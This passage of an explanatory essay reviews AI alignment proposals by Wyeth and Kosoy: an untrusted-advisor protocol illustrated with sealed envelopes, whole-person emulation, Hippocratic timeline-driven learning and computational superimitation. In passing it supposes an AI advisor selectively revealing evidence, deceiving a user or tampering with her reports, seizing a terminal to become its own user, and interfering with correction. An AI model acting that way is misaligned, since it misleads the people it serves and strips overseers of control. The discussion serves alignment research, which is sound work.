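Wyeth uses a gamble, described here with sealed envelopes, to illustrate what a protocol might do. You can take 6 dollars, or draw one of ten envelopes at random and win 10 dollars if it contains a 1. Each envelope is equally likely to contain a 0 or a 1, so the gamble is worth 5 dollars on average. An advisor you don't trust can open some of the envelopes.

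If the advisor opens seven and they all contain a 1, the gamble is worth at least 7 dollars, and you should take it. If the advisor opens only five and they all contain a 1, you should refuse, because it may have left the other five closed after finding that they contain zeros. But if you know that the advisor can't break the seals on the closed five, it can't have left them closed because of their contents, so they are worth the usual 5 dollars on average. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 dollars, and you should take it. In Wyeth's version, the seals are mathematical functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

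The rule, then, is to assume the worst about anything the advisor could have selected and to use ordinary probabilities for the rest. To limit what the advisor can select, Wyeth would by default let it only prove or disprove statements that the principal chooses, with a program checking each proof. The advisor could then choose only whether to produce a proof, so 100 requests would give it at most 100 yes-or-no choices with which to influence the principal.

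One commenter objected that "harm" already refers to human values, which are too complicated and fragile for mathematical guarantees. Wyeth replied that nobody has to specify the values, because the proof only has to show that any principal is not harmed, as judged by their own values. He also said he wanted a guarantee about expected harm, not a proof about everything that might follow from a piece of advice.

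The reply is sound but limited. Taylor's bound on quantilizers also holds for every hidden cost without anyone having to list the costs, and the envelope rule works no matter what you want the money for. In decision theory, a perfectly consistent agent can't expect to lose from free information, whatever its goals, if it accounts for how the information was selected. But people are not perfectly consistent, so a proof about real principals has to assume something about how they use advice.

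For example, the nurse might ask for a proof that a drug pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams an hour. The advisor supplies one and the checker accepts it. But the nurse has forgotten that this patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly, so 10 milligrams an hour is too much for him. She would have checked on him every hour, but because of the proof she leaves him until morning. The proof is correct, but the advice still harms him because it changes how she divides her attention. Advice might also change what she values, and we would then need to specify whether the guarantee refers to her values before or after the advice.

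Neither the proposal's imitation step nor the protocol therefore needs a description of human values, but the safety argument still needs a principal whose judgement reliably serves those values. This need grows with each round, because an imitator takes over as principal. Suppose each imitator gives quiet patients 2 per cent less weight than its predecessor did. Nobody would notice the change in any one round, but after 20 rounds a third of the original weight would be gone (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Designers could compare each imitator with the original nurse, but only on decisions she still understands.

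The imitators also have to judge advice that no person has received. When a commenter asked how the records could prepare them for this, Wyeth answered that he expected researchers to solve such generalization problems before any AI becomes dangerous. Byrnes's doubt that imitators can learn as people do also applies here.

Wyeth estimated a 25 per cent chance of catastrophic failure even if people carried out the plan correctly, though he thought such a failure might come early enough to recover from. He also said most of the mathematics, including the design of the protocol, remained to be done. He later doubted that the plan was workable, because a language model can do a vast amount of calculation during training and store the results, so nobody can be confident about what it can't work out. In the gamble, the advisor might have broken the strong seals long before you met it. Wyeth still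 thinks the proposal is useful as a simplified problem for theorists.

### Back to copying one person

A few months later, Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, dropped the advisor because he could not see how anyone would verify that it was no smarter than intended. His simpler plan is to imitate one person so closely that the imitator amounts to an emulation of that person's mind, then run it faster and let it write its own software tools.

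To make prediction easier, the designers would give the learner recordings of the person's brain activity. With recordings from the moment of action, the learner could read off a decision the person had already made, so the designers would supply older and older recordings as training went on. Wyeth considers the person's surroundings the biggest obstacle, because the learner also has to predict anything there that affects the person but is missing from the recordings.

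The original proposal relied on Cohen and Hutter's argument that advanced imitation probably would not cause extinction. By September 2025, Wyeth suspected that imitation by very large neural networks is not safe by default, although some safe method should exist. He also expected an emulation to drift from the original person unless it kept studying them.

This plan returns to an objective without latent variables but gives up much of the extra ability. Wyeth expects emulations to fall further and further behind AI systems trained in other ways. He also suggests that any AI that serves a person well across many tasks will need a model of that person so detailed that it is effectively an emulation. If he is right, a system designed to infer someone's values would still have to emulate that person.

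### Using the person's own forecasts as the score

In 2021, Kosoy proposed Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, a way for an AI to improve on a person's work by predicting the person's own verdict on it. Suppose the nurse is leading a year-long project to reduce untreated pain in her hospital. She and the AI share a keyboard, and at each step the AI either acts or lets her act. She regularly reports a timeline, which gives the probability that she will have succeeded or failed by various dates if the AI gives her no more help.

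By watching her, the AI learns what she tends to do and how her forecasts change afterwards. In time it may foresee that she will regret an action before she foresees it herself.

The "Hippocratic" part is a rule that the AI must not make failure more likely than it would be without the AI. Never acting would satisfy the rule but achieve nothing, so the AI can instead quantilize over short periods. For instance, it can draw five samples of what the nurse might do in the next hour and choose the one it predicts will leave her most optimistic about eventually succeeding.

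Suppose she reports a 1 per cent chance of a disaster in the next hour and a 30 per cent chance that the project will succeed. Choosing the best of five samples raises the chance of disaster to at most 5 per cent. If the AI expects its choice to lead to success 40 per cent of the time when there is no disaster, the overall chance of success is at least 0.95 × 40 per cent, or 38 per cent. This is higher than her 30 per cent, so the AI acts. If it expects only 31 per cent, that minimum falls to about 29.5 per cent, and it leaves the keyboard to her.

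Repeated quantilization can let harm build up, as with the ten missed checks, but here the AI gets a new forecast before each choice. After eight missed checks, a nurse who understood the danger would report a higher chance of failure, and the AI would have to take that into account.

An AI that works this way doesn't need a concept of pain. It learns from recorded actions and reported numbers, so it passes the objective test. Kosoy's full specification fails the test because it has the AI maximize its estimate of the user's unknown utility function, subject to the Hippocratic rule. She offers quantilization as proof that at least one useful strategy obeys the rule.

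In the quantilizing version, the meaning of "success" depends on human latent variables, because the nurse defines it using her own idea of pain. The safety argument also requires her forecasts to be accurate. If she wrongly believes that quiet patients are comfortable, she will report that the project is going well, and the AI will favour actions that leave her with this impression. Quantilizing limits the hidden harm the AI can do in any one hour to five times what she would do on average. Kosoy treats deceiving the nurse or tampering with her reports as a kind of failure, so the same limit applies to manipulation, provided the nurse's forecasts account for that possibility.

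Making calibrated forecasts is hard for a person, but Kosoy's earlier designs required more of the user. One required the user's most likely action to be the best one. Another required the user to take the best action sometimes and never to cause an irreversible disaster. The timeline version allows for users who might cause a disaster, as long as they can estimate the risk.

The gain in ability is modest, because the AI can only choose among things the nurse might well have done. Kosoy accepts this limit for the sake of safety. Byrnes doubts that even obtaining the predictions would be safe. To predict how the nurse's next original idea will turn out, the AI must already have had the idea and worked through its consequences. He thinks a program can learn to do that only by pursuing goals of its own.

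### Inferring what the user wants

By 2023, Kosoy's main proposal was physicalist superimitation, which she has since renamed Computational Superimitation (COSI). As she describes it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a superimitator takes another agent's policy and pursues the same goals significantly better. For every hypothesis about what the universe is like, the AI would do the following:

1. Find the agents. Something counts as an agent if it pursues some goal well, given some set of starting beliefs, and if describing the goal and beliefs is simpler than describing its behaviour directly.
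2. Find the user. The AI starts running in a room with the user, who reads its screen while a camera watches. The two affect each other more directly than the AI and any other agent do. If a hypothesis contains no such user, or more than one, the AI discards it.
3. Infer the user's utility function.

It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, averaged over the remaining hypotheses.

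This requires far more knowledge of the nurse than copying her does. The AI has to work out where she ends and her surroundings begin. When she reaches for the medicine cabinet, her "action" could be the movement of her arm, the signals in her nerves or the thought that came before. The AI must also avoid mistaking the camera's signal for the nurse. And it has to use its hypothesis about how she works to infer what she would do in situations she has never faced.

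Then the AI has to explain the nurse's choices. She withheld the dose from three of the ten patients who grimaced. The goal of withholding it from those three would fit her choices perfectly, but describing that goal takes as long as describing what she did, so the AI would reject it as contrived. The goal of relieving pain without causing side effects is simpler, though it may mean treating some of her choices as mistakes. The AI would also reject the exactly reversed values that worried Armstrong, because if the nurse held them, she would be pursuing them very badly.

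Kosoy acknowledges that this method can presumably infer the nurse's goals exactly only if she pursues them perfectly, in which case the AI could not improve on her. If she is imperfect, errors in the inferred goals could outweigh the benefit of better planning. Kosoy hopes that faster computing would let the AI find better plans than the nurse's for the same goals. She also conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour would almost completely determine its goals, but later noted that the conjecture was false as she had stated it. A different version may be true.

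Superimitation fails the objective test, because its objective is the user's utility function. Kosoy is trying to solve the pointers problem rather than avoid it. She deals with differing concepts by describing everything, including the user and the AI, in terms of the computations the universe carries out. The happiness of a stranger in Mumbai would presumably be a fact about the computations in that stranger's brain. In the 2023 version, this language could not express a wish that some computation never happen, which is a serious gap if the computation is someone's suffering. Kosoy has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory.

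In return, the design places no limits on the AI's knowledge, its methods or the size of its effects. The AI could relieve pain with treatments the nurse would never have thought of and could not understand. But a superimitator would also lose the protection a quantilizer gets from staying close to human behaviour, so nothing limits the harm it could do if it has inferred the wrong goals.

In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, Wyeth (2026) doubts that anyone can specify even the user precisely enough. If designers define the user as whoever has access to a certain terminal, the AI could seize the terminal and become its own user. Kosoy's design partly addresses this by identifying the user when the AI starts running and considering only the user's past, so seizing the terminal later would not change whose goals count.

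Learning the goals gradually instead creates a timing problem, according to the same post. An AI may need to be quite capable before it can learn what a person wants, and a capable AI can interfere when people try to correct it. An imitator that learns from finished records is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't have to act in the world while it learns.

Wyeth also warns that COSI rests on assumptions that very few people understand well enough to question, and hopes its developers won't build it just because they have decided on their own that it is right. Kosoy replies that she would want a much more developed theory and tests on small-scale models before building it. She would support a worldwide moratorium on such AI that also applied to her own group. Without one, she would not promise to wait for academic agreement if a dangerous AI was about to emerge elsewhere.

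Nobody is close to building a superimitator. In 2023, Kosoy called the proposal informal and expected it to be studied in simplified mathematical models before anyone could implement it. Her group has two members, herself and Alex Appel. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she described superimitation as one candidate among possible approaches and asked for money to hire a third researcher, but raised none.
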